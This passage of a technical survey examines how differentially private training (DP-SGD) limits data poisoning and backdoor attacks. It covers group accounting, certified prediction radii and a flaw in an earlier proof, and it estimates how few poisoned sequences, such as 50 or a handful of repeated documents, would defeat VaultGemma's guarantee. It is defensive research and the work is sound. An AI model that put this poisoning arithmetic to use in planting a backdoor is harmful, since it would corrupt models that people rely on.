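DP-SGD samples its batches at random, so its guarantee isn't exactly Gaussian, but it can come close. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined guarantee of many private steps, suitably scaled, approaches a Gaussian one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that when the noise multiplier σ is large compared with the sampling rate q, one step behaves much like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. For one record, μ is then about q/σ for a single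 step and roughly q√T/σ over T steps.

For the run that Abadi and colleagues analysed, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, this gives μ ≈ 0.25. From a baseline of 1%, the Gaussian limit first exceeds 50% at k = 10. The group formula, applied to their published values of ε ≈ 1.26 and δ = 0.00001, gives a limit that exceeds 50% at k = 4. The figure of 10 is an estimate because it rests on an approximation. Proving it would require an accountant that bounds the effect of k records directly.

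*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to build one. Each of the attacker's k records enters each batch with probability q, so the number that enter, j, follows a binomial distribution. With k = 10 and q = 0.01, 90.4% of batches contain no poisoned records, 9.1% contain one, and 0.4% contain two or more. Clipping keeps the length of each record's gradient to at most C, so j poisoned records can move the gradient sum by at most jC.

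In units of C, the noisy sum without poison follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the worst case, the poisoned sum follows a mixture of normal distributions with means j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each weighted by the probability of that j. Ganesh proves that detecting k added records is never easier than telling these two distributions apart, and a privacy accountant can then combine the training steps numerically. With batches of fixed size, each poisoned record also replaces a clean one, so the largest shift doubles to 2jC.

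This calculation also avoids a numerical problem. To guarantee a given δ for k records, the older method needs a one-record guarantee with a much smaller δ, which can be too small for the software to calculate accurately. For 2,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, Ganesh found that this software limitation made a function in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library return an infinite ε for nine or more records, even though some protection remained.

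Apart from small numerical errors, Ganesh's calculation gives the exact group guarantee for an attacker who can see the model after every step. Most poisoners care only about the finished model, so they may have less power than such an attacker.

To calculate a limit on poisoning, a defender needs the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps, not just a published ε and δ. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*, found that two combinations of sampling rate and noise with the same (ε, δ) can protect groups of records very differently. Ganesh's analysis suggests that this is partly because the sampling rate determines how often several poisoned records enter the same batch.

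### The role of baseline success

All these limits compare private training on poisoned data with the same private training on clean data, not with ordinary training. Private models are often less accurate than ordinary ones, so an attacker who wants a mistake may get one without poisoning anything. If ordinary training mislabels the target image in 0.1% of runs and private training on clean data does so in 10%, then p₀ is 10%, and the limits are calculated from that figure.

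The baseline also depends on how specific the attacker's goal is. Consider a private classifier with ten classes and an accuracy of 70%. An attacker who would accept any wrong label has a baseline of about 30%. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label has a baseline of about 3.3%, if the errors are spread evenly. At ε = 0.1, the limit passes 50% at 6 poisoned records for the first attacker and 28 for the second. These baselines are averages over images, and an image that the model often misclassifies may have a much higher one.

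A defender can estimate p₀ by running the private training procedure many times on clean data with fresh randomness, but the estimate needs a margin for chance. In the method that Jagielski and colleagues use to measure privacy, an outcome that never occurs in 500 runs could still have a probability of up to 1.1%. A defender who trained 500 clean models and never saw the attacker's result would have to assume a p₀ of about 1%. Showing that p₀ is much lower would take many more runs.

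The defender often doesn't have a clean copy of the data to train on. But the privacy inequality holds in both directions, so the defender can train on the data as received and work out what clean training could have predicted. A certified radius relies on using the inequality in this direction.

### Inputs that contain a trigger

The limits also apply to backdoors, where the attacker alters the input as well as the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph with a white square in the corner as class 0. Once the photograph and the square are fixed, the classification depends only on the model, so it counts as post-processing.

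Researchers usually measure a backdoor by the share of triggered inputs it redirects. This share lies between 0 and 1, so the area argument applies to it too. The expected share after poisoning is at most e^(kε) times the expected share for private models trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered inputs, plus the usual δ term.

The baseline must therefore come from testing clean private models on inputs that contain the trigger. At ε = 0.1, if clean models put 2% of photographs with the trigger in class 0, the limit passes 50% at 33 poisoned records. If the trigger covers much of the object, or has a pattern that causes misclassification even without poisoning, clean models might already put 40% of these photographs in class 0, and the limit would pass 50% at 3 poisoned records. The baseline is higher still if the attacker can examine the finished model and then pick the most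 effective trigger, because p₀ becomes the probability that at least one of the permitted triggers works on a clean model.

Rose and Oprea and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* use a stricter standard, under which the poisoned model's prediction on the triggered input must match the clean model's prediction on the original input. Private training can't ensure this, because it doesn't limit how a clean model responds to a changed input. Both methods therefore add random noise to the input at test time and set separate limits on the trigger's size and the number of poisons.

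## Certifying a single prediction of a privately trained model

A certificate starts from the predictions of models trained on the data as received, so the defender doesn't need a clean copy. It proves that no change of up to k records could alter the majority answer on a given input. If the attacker changed at most k records, the proof covers the clean dataset, so training on it would have led to the same answer. The largest k for which the proof holds is the prediction's certified radius.

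A certificate shows only that the poisoned examples didn't determine the prediction, not that the prediction is correct. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at k, the share of test inputs on which the majority prediction is correct and the certified radius is at least k.

### From votes to a certified radius

The defender trains many models with DP-SGD on the same data and settings, but draws fresh batches and noise for each. Each model then classifies the test input. The share of models that predict a class estimates the probability that a single training run produces a model predicting that class. The proof concerns the true probabilities, so the defender has to account for sampling error in these estimates.

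A Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the probability that a trained model predicts a given class, using the number of models out of N that predict it. The lower limit is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with a small chance, such as 0.1%. If all N models agree, the lower limit solves p^N = 0.001, which gives 93.3% for 100 models and 99.3% for 1,000. If 900 of 1,000 models agree, it is about 86.7%. Let p1 be the lower limit for the top class and p2 the upper limit for the runner-up. The simplest choice is p2 = 1 − p1, which allows for all the remaining probability belonging to one class. If p1 is not above p2, the defender abstains.

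The next step is to compute the privacy profile for k changes, δ_k(ε), which is the smallest δ that holds at each ε when k records change instead of one. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives a lower limit on the top class's probability for any dataset within k changes of the received one:

probability of the top class ≥ e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ_k(ε))

Every ε gives a valid limit, so the defender uses the highest. The same reasoning applies to the event that a model chooses anything other than the runner-up, which has a probability of at least 1 − p2 on the received data. A lower limit on that event is also an upper limit on the runner-up. The top class must therefore stay ahead if

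max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ_k(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p2 − δ_k(ε)) > 1

This test comes from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. The defender repeats it for different values of k and reports the largest k that passes.

The maximum includes negative values of ε, which can improve the result considerably. Suppose a procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for one record, p1 is 90% and p2 is 10%. Ten changes can multiply or divide a probability by up to 2.72. Dividing 90% by 2.72 leaves only 33.1% for the top class. But all other answers together can rise only from 10% to 27.2%, so the top class keeps at least 72.8%. This second limit comes from the negative values of ε. The certified radius is 16, because 16 changes can raise the other answers to at most 49.5%, while 17 could raise them to 54.7%.

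For a procedure that satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, the Gaussian group bound reduces the test to a short formula:

k < (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)) / (2μ)

Here μ is the value for one record. Halving μ doubles the radius. A stronger majority increases the radius only through Φ⁻¹, which grows slowly as p1 nears 100%.

### The first certificates and the error in them

*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions. An earlier theorem by Ma and colleagues limited only an average cost. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on MNIST, 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 500 networks on CIFAR-10, each using a subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They counted each addition or removal of a record as one change, so replacing a record counted as two.

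They combined the models either by counting one vote from each or by averaging the probabilities that the models assigned to each class. Voting gave larger radii for inputs on which the models were moderately confident, because it ignores each model's uncertainty. Averaging gave larger radii for the inputs on which the models were most confident.

Their test was looser than the one above. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, it divided the top class's probability by e^ε and multiplied the runner-up's by e^ε, but did not use the limit on the combined probability of all other answers. In the example with ε = 0.1, this gives a radius of 10 instead of 16. Their best results came from Rényi differential privacy, which describes many steps of Gaussian noise more precisely than a single (ε, δ) pair does. It limits an average of powers of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities on two datasets.

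A theorem specific to DP-SGD was proposed to extend the Rényi guarantee from one record to r records. It replaces the sampling rate q with 1 − (1 − q)^r, the chance that a batch contains at least one of the r records, and leaves the noise multiplier σ unchanged. In May 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reported an error in the proof, which assumes that r records together can move the gradient sum by at most one clipping norm, C. Clipping guarantees this only for a single record, and r records in the same batch can move the sum by as much as rC.

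The size of the error depends on how often poisons share a batch. In the MNIST experiments, the median radius was 127 and batches held about 128 of the 60,000 images. With 127 poisons, about 23.8% of batches would contain at least one, and 3.1% would contain two or more. The poisons could shift a batch's sum by 0.271C on average, but the theorem allows for only 0.238C. When the noise is large compared with the sampling rate, the average shift largely determines the guarantee, so although the published radii have no valid proof, some may be close to what a correct proof would give.

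The table gives the median radius, then the largest, from Liu and colleagues' experiments. The bagging baseline trains each model on a small random sample of the data, and the partition baseline trains each on a separate part.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Rests on the faulty theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, votes | 127, 147 | 89, 147 | 3, 13 | Yes |
| Rényi, average probabilities | 94, 193 | 54, 184 | 3, 17 | Yes |
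| Bagging | 80, 80 | 57, 80 | 4, 8 | No |
| Partitions | 118, 125 | Not given | 4, 7 | No |

The error also affects the paper's main comparisons, including its claims that the Rényi method reached 52.21% certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 80, where no baseline exceeded 27.23%, and that it more than doubled the largest radius of earlier methods. The paper also gives much smaller radii for its (ε, δ) method, with a median of 35 on MNIST, but doesn't specify whether these use the same theorem.

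The correction published in 2026 keeps 1 − (1 − q)^r as the chance that a batch contains any poisoned examples, but divides σ by r. The resulting bound is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every such batch as if it contained all r poisoned examples. In the MNIST example, the bound would use a shift of 127C for 23.8% of batches, although nearly all of those batches would contain one or two poisoned examples.

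### Exact accounting for k changed records

A better method, like Ganesh's group accounting, counts how many of the changed records enter each batch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* first splits the k changes into r₊ additions and r₋ removals, where r₊ + r₋ = k. The attacker may choose any split, so there are k + 1 cases to check. With two changes, the attacker could add two records, remove two, or add one and remove one.

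In each case, two distributions describe the worst that can happen to one noisy gradient sum. On the received data, the sum includes any of the r₋ records that entered the batch. On the changed data, it includes any of the r₊ added records instead. The number that enter follows a binomial distribution, and in the worst case the added and removed records push the sum in opposite directions. In units of C, the two distributions are

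P = Σᵢ Binomial(i; r₋, q) · N(i, σ²)

Q = Σⱼ Binomial(j; r₊, q) · N(−j, σ²)

where N(i, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean i and standard deviation σ. If q = 0.01 and the attacker adds one record and removes another, P has mean 0 with weight 99% and mean 1 with weight 1%, while Q has mean 0 with weight 99% and mean −1 with weight 1%. If the attacker adds two records, P has mean 0 with certainty. Q has mean 0 with weight 98.01%, mean −1 with weight 1.98% and mean −2 with weight 0.01%.

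An accountant then combines the steps. For any value of the noisy sum, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its densities under P and Q. Losses from successive steps add up, so the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of the steps' distributions. When P and Q are mixtures, this convolution has no simple formula, but software can compute it numerically by dividing the range of losses into small intervals. The software rounds pessimistically, so the resulting privacy profile is an upper bound. The defender runs the test from the previous section on each case's profile and accepts k only if every case passes.

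Checking each split of additions and removals separately can give a larger certified radius than merging their profiles first. The merged profile takes the largest δ at each ε, and these values may come from different splits, so it can represent a more powerful attack than any single split allows.

The result is tight for a defender who knows only the training procedure and the vote shares. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues proved in 2024 that some datasets and gradients produce exactly the distributions P and Q, so no accountant could prove a smaller privacy loss for every possible dataset. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the assignment of classes to models that fits the observed votes and is easiest for the attacker to overturn. So if the test fails, the attack would work for some model and dataset. To certify more, the defender would have to use facts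 about the actual network or data. Mahloujifar and colleagues also derived tight group bounds for DP-SGD by constructing worst-case pairs of distributions, and found them significantly better than earlier bounds in some settings.

This worst case assumes that every added record has a gradient of full length C, that all of these gradients point the same way at every step, and that the attacker sees every noisy sum. Actual attacks are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the number of poisons needed to change a prediction may be much larger than its certified radius.

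### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The researchers took ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it privately on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for 8 passes over the data, with σ = 3, C = 1 and an average batch size of 128. They used 50 randomly altered versions of each image, which improves the accuracy of private training. ResNet-18 normally rescales its internal values using the average of the current batch, which would let one record affect the gradients of others, so the researchers fixed the averages at their pretrained values. The certificate covers only the records used in private training and does not protect against poisons in ImageNet.

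For these models, exact accounting gave higher certified accuracy than accounting based on Rényi differential privacy. Certified accuracy fell with more passes over the data, because each pass adds to the privacy loss. The paper plots these results as curves, but its settings are enough to estimate the radius for a given vote. On CIFAR-10, q is 128/50,000 and 8 passes take 3,125 steps, so the Gaussian approximation gives μ ≈ 0.048 for one record. This corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, a very strong privacy guarantee. The table uses 99.9% confidence and p2 = 1 − p1.

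| Vote | p1 | Estimated certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 55.1% | 2 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 86.7% | 23 |
| 100 of 100 | 93.3% | 31 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.3% | 51 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 99.93% | 67 |

Compared with exact accounting, the approximation overstates the larger radii here by a few records. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the certificate covers only about 51 added records, or 0.1% of the training set. If the attacker replaces records instead of adding them, it covers about 25. Training for 15 passes instead of 8 would reduce the radius of 51 to about 37.

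Voting across partitions gives similar certificates without private training. The defender splits the data into separate parts and trains one ordinary model on each. Each added or removed record affects only one part, so k such changes affect at most k votes, and the prediction can't change if the top class leads by more than 2k votes. This method needs no confidence interval, but with 100 parts the radius can't exceed 49, and each CIFAR-10 model trains on only 500 images. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the median radius on MNIST was 118 for partition voting and 127 for private training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it was 4 for voting and 3 for private training. The faulty theorem could only have inflated the figures for private training, so these results don't establish that private training certifies more.

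### Adding noise to the test input

To certify a prediction against a backdoor, the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test input before each model votes. Let s be the standard deviation of this noise and ρ the trigger's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes). The trigger then shifts the noisy input by ρ/s standard deviations, much as a poison shifts a noisy gradient sum. The privacy accounting can therefore include the noisy input as one more step after training.

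In the Gaussian approximation, k poisons and a trigger produce a combined shift of √((kμ)² + (ρ/s)²). If p2 = 1 − p1, the prediction is certified as long as this shift is less than Φ⁻¹(p1). For the CIFAR-10 settings above, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models on noisy inputs allows a combined shift of up to 2.46. A trigger of length s reduces the certified number of poisons from 51 to 47, and one of length 2s reduces it to 30. With a trigger of length 2.5s, the prediction can't be certified even if there are no poisons.

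Such a certificate covers only faint triggers. In one MNIST experiment, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* set both s and the permitted trigger length to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the white 3 × 3 square that Khan and Abusaqer stamped on their digits has a length of 3 on a black background. Certifying a prediction against this square would require s to exceed 1.2 even if 1,000 models agreed. Noise that strong is larger than the difference between black and white, so the models would be unlikely to agree on a prediction.

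Rose and Oprea published a related method in October 2026 that adds randomness to the data instead of the gradients. Each model trains on a small random sample of the records, with noise added to the images and, optionally, some labels flipped at random. The trainer can then use any learning algorithm. Rose and Oprea compare the results with and without poison using f-divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ. One of these, the hockey-stick divergence, defines a privacy profile, so their certificates and those for DP-SGD use much the same mathematics.

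The main difference is what the attacker may do. DP-SGD covers records with any content. Rose and Oprea also consider attackers who can alter each image only slightly, as in a clean-label attack, and their method can then certify a prediction against more poisons. If a sample contains j poisons, each altered by a length of at most a, the alterations have a combined length of at most a√j. A trigger of length ρ raises this bound to √(a²j + ρ²). The method computes the divergence for each possible j and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each j. It covers altered records but not added or removed ones.

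On a task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, they certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor attacker who had altered 2% of the training set, or about 260 of roughly 13,000 images, each by a length of at most 1. An earlier method that added noise to the whole training set without sampling could not certify any images when more than 0.5% of the training set was altered. The advantage holds only when the alterations are small. On the full MNIST dataset without a trigger, limiting changes to a length of 2 per image gave almost the same certificates as allowing unlimited changes. Flipping labels at random improved the certificates only on tasks with two classes, probably because a wrong label removes more of what a model needs to learn than noise in an image does.

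### How a certificate can be wrong

The most common mistake is to calculate the privacy guarantee for one sampling method and train with another. The mixtures P and Q assume independent (Poisson) sampling, so they don't cover the shuffled batches that most training software uses. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* compared the two methods for one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 0.000001. At σ = 0.5, ε was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. At σ = 1.3, it was below 0.031 and above 0.26, respectively. Shuffling gives weaker privacy partly because each record appears exactly once per pass, so the batches without the changed record can help an observer work out which batch contains it.

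A defender who has already trained with shuffled batches can still get a valid but much weaker certificate. Shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order, in which each record appears once per pass at a known position, so the fixed order's μ also holds for shuffling. With σ = 3, that μ is 1/3 for one pass and √8/3, or 0.94, for eight. Using 0.94 instead of 0.048 lowers the largest radius for 1,000 models from 51 to 2. Opacus, the software used for the ResNet-18 experiments, offers Poisson sampling, which avoids this problem.

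Too few models can also make a certificate impossible or unreliable. At 99.9% confidence with p2 = 1 − p1, nine models can't certify anything even if they all agree, because the lower limit on p1 is only 46.4%. The confidence level applies to each test input separately, so a defender who certifies 10,000 inputs at 99.9% should expect up to ten of the intervals to be wrong. The intervals are valid only if the defender fixes the number of models in advance and counts every one. Adding models until a prediction passes, or discarding runs that trained badly, invalidates the stated confidence level.

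Choosing the settings can introduce another error. Liu and colleagues note that finding a good combination of noise, sampling rate and clipping norm usually requires a search. If the defender compares settings by training on the poisoned data, the attacker can influence which ones are chosen, and a privacy accountant that covers only the final runs doesn't include this influence. The defender can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on separate, trusted data.

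Finally, the certificate covers the majority vote, not any single model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models agree and the certified radius is 23. The proof guarantees only that the majority would stay the same after 23 changes. Under the Gaussian limit, those changes could reduce the chance that any one model gives this answer from 86.7% to just over 50%, and 10 changes could reduce it to 74%. A defender who wants the certified answer must therefore keep all the models and query each of them. This can weaken the privacy of the people in the data, because 1,000 models together reveal more than one. It doesn't affect the certificate, which depends only on the distribution each model is drawn from.

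## Finding the poison count at which the guarantee says nothing

Every limit on poisoning that follows from differential privacy rises with the number of poisons, k. Eventually it permits the attack to succeed, and from then on the bound is vacuous: still true, but no use to a defender. The rise is gradual, so the defender has to choose a level at which to stop relying on it. A level of 50% makes sense because past it the attack may succeed more often than it fails, and the majority vote behind a certified prediction may change. The Gaussian limit passes 50% once k exceeds

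−Φ⁻¹(p0) / μ

where p0 is the baseline success and μ is the privacy measure for one record. With a baseline of 1%, this comes to 2.33/μ. A defender who wants to keep the attack's success below 5% can rely on the limit only up to 0.68/μ, less than a third as many poisons.

We can apply this formula to published training settings to calculate a poison count for a small image classifier and for VaultGemma, a language model Google pretrained with differential privacy. The counts are approximations, not certificates, because μ is approximate.

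### Estimating μ from the training settings

Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived a formula for DP-SGD with sampling rate q, noise multiplier σ and T steps:

μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

It comes from asking how much evidence each training step gives about whether a record is in the data. The record enters the batch with probability q, and can then shift the noisy gradient sum by up to 1/σ standard deviations. Let x be the position of the noisy sum, in standard deviations, along the direction of that shift. The value x is more or less likely with the record than without it by a factor of

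1 + q(e^(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)) − 1)

If the record is absent, this factor averages 1 and has a variance of q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Evidence accumulates over the steps, so the total variance after T steps is T times as large, and μ is its square root. When there are many steps and each reveals little, the accumulated evidence is approximately Gaussian, by a central limit theorem that Dong and colleagues proved.

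For large σ, the formula reduces to the simpler q√T/σ. At σ = 3 the two differ by 3%, but at VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 the full formula gives a μ 2.2 times as large. Koskela and Honkela point out in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) that neither formula is a strict upper bound, and they expect the approximation to be inaccurate when there are few steps.

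Bu and colleagues trained digit classifiers on the 60,000 images of MNIST at several noise levels and published μ for each. The last column of the table adds the smallest number of poisons at which the Gaussian limit exceeds 50% when the baseline is 1%.

| σ | Passes over the data | Test accuracy | ε at δ = 0.00001 | μ | Poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | 0.83 | 0.23 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 96.6% | 2.32 | 0.57 | 5 |
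| 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | 5.07 | 1.13 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 97.6% | 9.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | 31.12 | 4.78 | 1 |

An ε below 1 is a strong guarantee for one person's data, but here it stops being useful against an attacker with 11 images. In the last row, a single poison could raise the attack's success rate from 1% to 99%.

### An image classifier against 500 poisons

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certified ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with much stronger privacy. With σ = 3, μ is about 0.049. Suppose 99% of models trained this way would give the same answer to some test image. Dividing 2.33 by μ gives about 47.4, so adding or removing up to 47 images cannot change the majority answer.

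With 500 poisons, equal to 1% of the dataset, the Gaussian limit allows an attack that fails only once in 10^109 training runs. Even a stronger majority answer is guaranteed to survive 500 changes at this noise level only if the chance of any other answer is below about 10^−132, and no feasible number of trained models could confirm that.

Covering 500 changes with a 99% majority requires more noise, with a μ of 0.0047 and therefore a σ of about 31, ten times the original. Since each batch has 128 images, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient would rise from 0.023C to 0.24C. Here C is the clipping norm, which is also the maximum length of the whole average gradient across all the model's parameters. In conventional terms, the guarantee would be an ε of about 0.012 at δ = 0.00001. If the attacker instead alters 500 images, which can count as 1,000 changes, σ has to be about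 62.

The trainer could instead keep σ at 3 and stop after 28 of the 3,125 steps, when the model has trained on about 3,600 images, or 7% of one pass through the data.

Collecting more data raises the number of poisons that the guarantee covers. With the batch size, noise and number of steps unchanged, μ is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so the guarantee would cover 500 poisons in a dataset of about 530,000 images. That is still 0.095% of the dataset, so under these settings, collecting more data would not extend the guarantee to an attacker who controls 1% of the data. If the trainer also adds steps to keep the number of passes constant, the number of poisons covered grows only with the square root of the dataset's size, and their share of the data shrinks.

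### VaultGemma's guarantee for one sequence and for many

*VaultGemma* describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained from scratch with DP-SGD. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on a mixture of 13 trillion tokens, with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. At 1,024 tokens each, the mixture contains about 12.7 billion sequences, so each would enter about four batches during the run.

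The textbook group formula uses only ε and δ. From a baseline of 1%, it limits an attacker with one poisoned sequence to 7.4% and an attacker with two to 54.6%. By this calculation, the guarantee stops being useful at two sequences.

With the training settings, the Gaussian formula gives μ ≈ 0.047, and its limit passes 50% at 50 sequences, about four in every billion of VaultGemma's training sequences. This μ happens to be almost the same as the image classifier's, although VaultGemma's dataset has 250,000 times as many records.

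| Poisons | CIFAR-10 classifier, Gaussian | VaultGemma, ε and δ only | VaultGemma, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 54.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | Over 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 25 | 13.6% | Over 99.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 55.0% | Over 99.9% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 99.1% |

The figure of 50 depends on the number of sequences, which is inferred from the token count. Trainers often set δ near one divided by the number of records. If Google used exactly that value, there were about 9.1 billion sequences, and the Gaussian limit passes 50% at a poison count of 36.

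Because Google sampled some documents repeatedly, a few poisoned documents can be enough to reach this number. If each one fits within one sequence and appears in the mixture seven times, the maximum, eight documents produce 56 poisoned sequences and exceed the limit. If each copy straddles two sequences, four documents are enough.

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor make about 660 sequences, 13 times as many as the Gaussian limit can usefully cover. Seven copies of each would make about 4,600 sequences, more than 90 times as many as the limit can usefully cover. Covering 660 sequences would require raising σ from 0.614 to about 3.7, and covering 4,600 would require raising it to about 26. Google could keep the noise in the average gradient unchanged by enlarging the batch in proportion to σ. But each sequence would then enter more batches, and raising σ and the batch size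 together could not take the limit beyond about 110 sequences.

The calculation shows that VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by 250 documents, but it doesn't show that the attack would succeed. Souly and colleagues trained their models without clipping or noise, and VaultGemma's training might make the same attack much harder.

### What repeated text reveals about influence

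Memorization researchers also ask how strongly many copies of a text can influence a private model. If a model reproduces a passage it could not have guessed, the copies in its training data must have changed its behaviour, as an attacker's copies are meant to.

Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million samples of its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test mostly missed the passages at risk, because a random sample consists largely of text that occurs once. They chose 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential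 privacy. With five attempts at each passage, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they used the Pile as a stand-in. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in VaultGemma's data, or never. Some passages may also be predictable from similar text, so a correct completion is weak evidence that the model learned the passage from its copies.

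One of their examples is harder to explain away. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the limit from the group formula comes almost entirely from the δ term. If the hash had been in only five training sequences, the formula would limit the probability of this result to about one in 2.6 million. Even across all 14,460 passages, the expected number of such successes would be below 0.006. The limit passes 50% only once the hash is in 13 sequences. If Google's guarantee holds, the hash was probably in considerably more than five. This is plausible, since software projects copy files that contain hashes, and Google's sampling included up to seven copies of some documents.

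Repetition had no such effect in an experiment with known counts. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times, then prompted four small models, including VaultGemma, with the text before each secret. Many secrets leaked after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma 2 2B revealed 88% of those that appeared ten times. After fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, none of the models revealed any secret in 9,600 attempts, including 960 for secrets that appeared 50 times.

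The guarantee doesn't explain why extraction failed at 50 copies. An ε of 5 at this δ corresponds to a μ of about 1.1, so the Gaussian limit on the chance of extraction passes 50% at six copies, even for a phone number with a one in 10 billion chance of being guessed. By 50 copies, the limit no longer rules anything out. Stronger attacks might have succeeded, and the privately trained models had also learned less of everything else. On a task with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy was 32.4% after private fine-tuning, no better than chance, and 54.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

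### What better accounting can and cannot repair

For the same VaultGemma training run, the group formula puts the limit at 2 sequences and the other method puts it at about 50. The group formula is so pessimistic because Google's ε describes outcomes with probabilities around one in 10 billion, and one sequence has an unusually large effect on those probabilities. A sequence enters only about four batches, but each time it can shift the gradient sum by 1.63 standard deviations, and very occasionally the noise makes that shift easy to detect.

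The Gaussian formula makes the opposite error for extremely rare outcomes, where it understates ε. At Google's δ, a μ of 0.047 implies an ε of about 0.26, while the numerical accountant returned 2.0, so the formula is unreliable for baselines such as one in a billion. It should be much closer for 50 sequences and a baseline of 1%, because the sequences enter batches about 200 times in total and no single entry is likely to decide the outcome.

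An accountant that handles k sequences directly would replace the approximation with a proof, but the software can fail for large groups. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) tried such a calculation for secrets that each appeared in about 100 records. In some cases, a total that should have equalled 1 came out above 20,000, because the software rounds pessimistically and the errors grew. They switched to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the privacy loss, which stayed stable but gives a looser limit because it ignores the rest of the distribution. In the Gaussian approximation for VaultGemma, a limit based on this divergence passes 50% at 39 sequences instead of 50.

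Batches with a size limit need separate privacy accounting. VaultGemma's training discarded sequences at random when a batch was too large for the hardware. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) explains that removing a record from a full batch lets another take its place, so the gradient sum can move by 2C instead of C. It proposes adding a random number of blank records to each batch, so that a blank takes the removed record's place.

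The effect should be tiny for VaultGemma. Its hardware settings imply that each batch had room for 524,288 sequences, almost nine standard deviations above the expected size. The chance that at least one batch overflowed during the whole run is roughly one in 10 trillion.

No privacy accountant can raise the count from 50 to 660 at these settings, because exact accounting for DP-SGD is already tight. Without further assumptions about the model, the data or what the attacker sees, the trainer can reach 660 only by adding more noise, taking fewer steps or using more data.

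### Why a private model that learns rare facts can learn false ones

Suppose 60 records in a large medical dataset report a rare side effect of a new drug, and nothing else in the data mentions it. A hospital would want its private model to learn this. Now suppose an attacker invented all 60 reports. The training data is identical in both cases, so the distribution of trained models is too, and any procedure that learns the side effect from true reports also learns it from false ones.

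This sets a minimum for every valid bound. If honest records raise the chance that the model asserts the side effect from 1% to 90%, no valid bound for the same number of poisons can be below 90%. In the Gaussian approximation, such an increase requires kμ to be at least 3.61. VaultGemma therefore can't reliably learn a fact of this kind from fewer than 78 sequences. The bound on its chance of asserting a false one passes 50% at 50 poisoned sequences. More noise raises both sequence counts in proportion.

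Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculated exactly how much k copies of a record can change the probability of an outcome under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. For even k, the largest possible change is

1 − e^(−kε/2)

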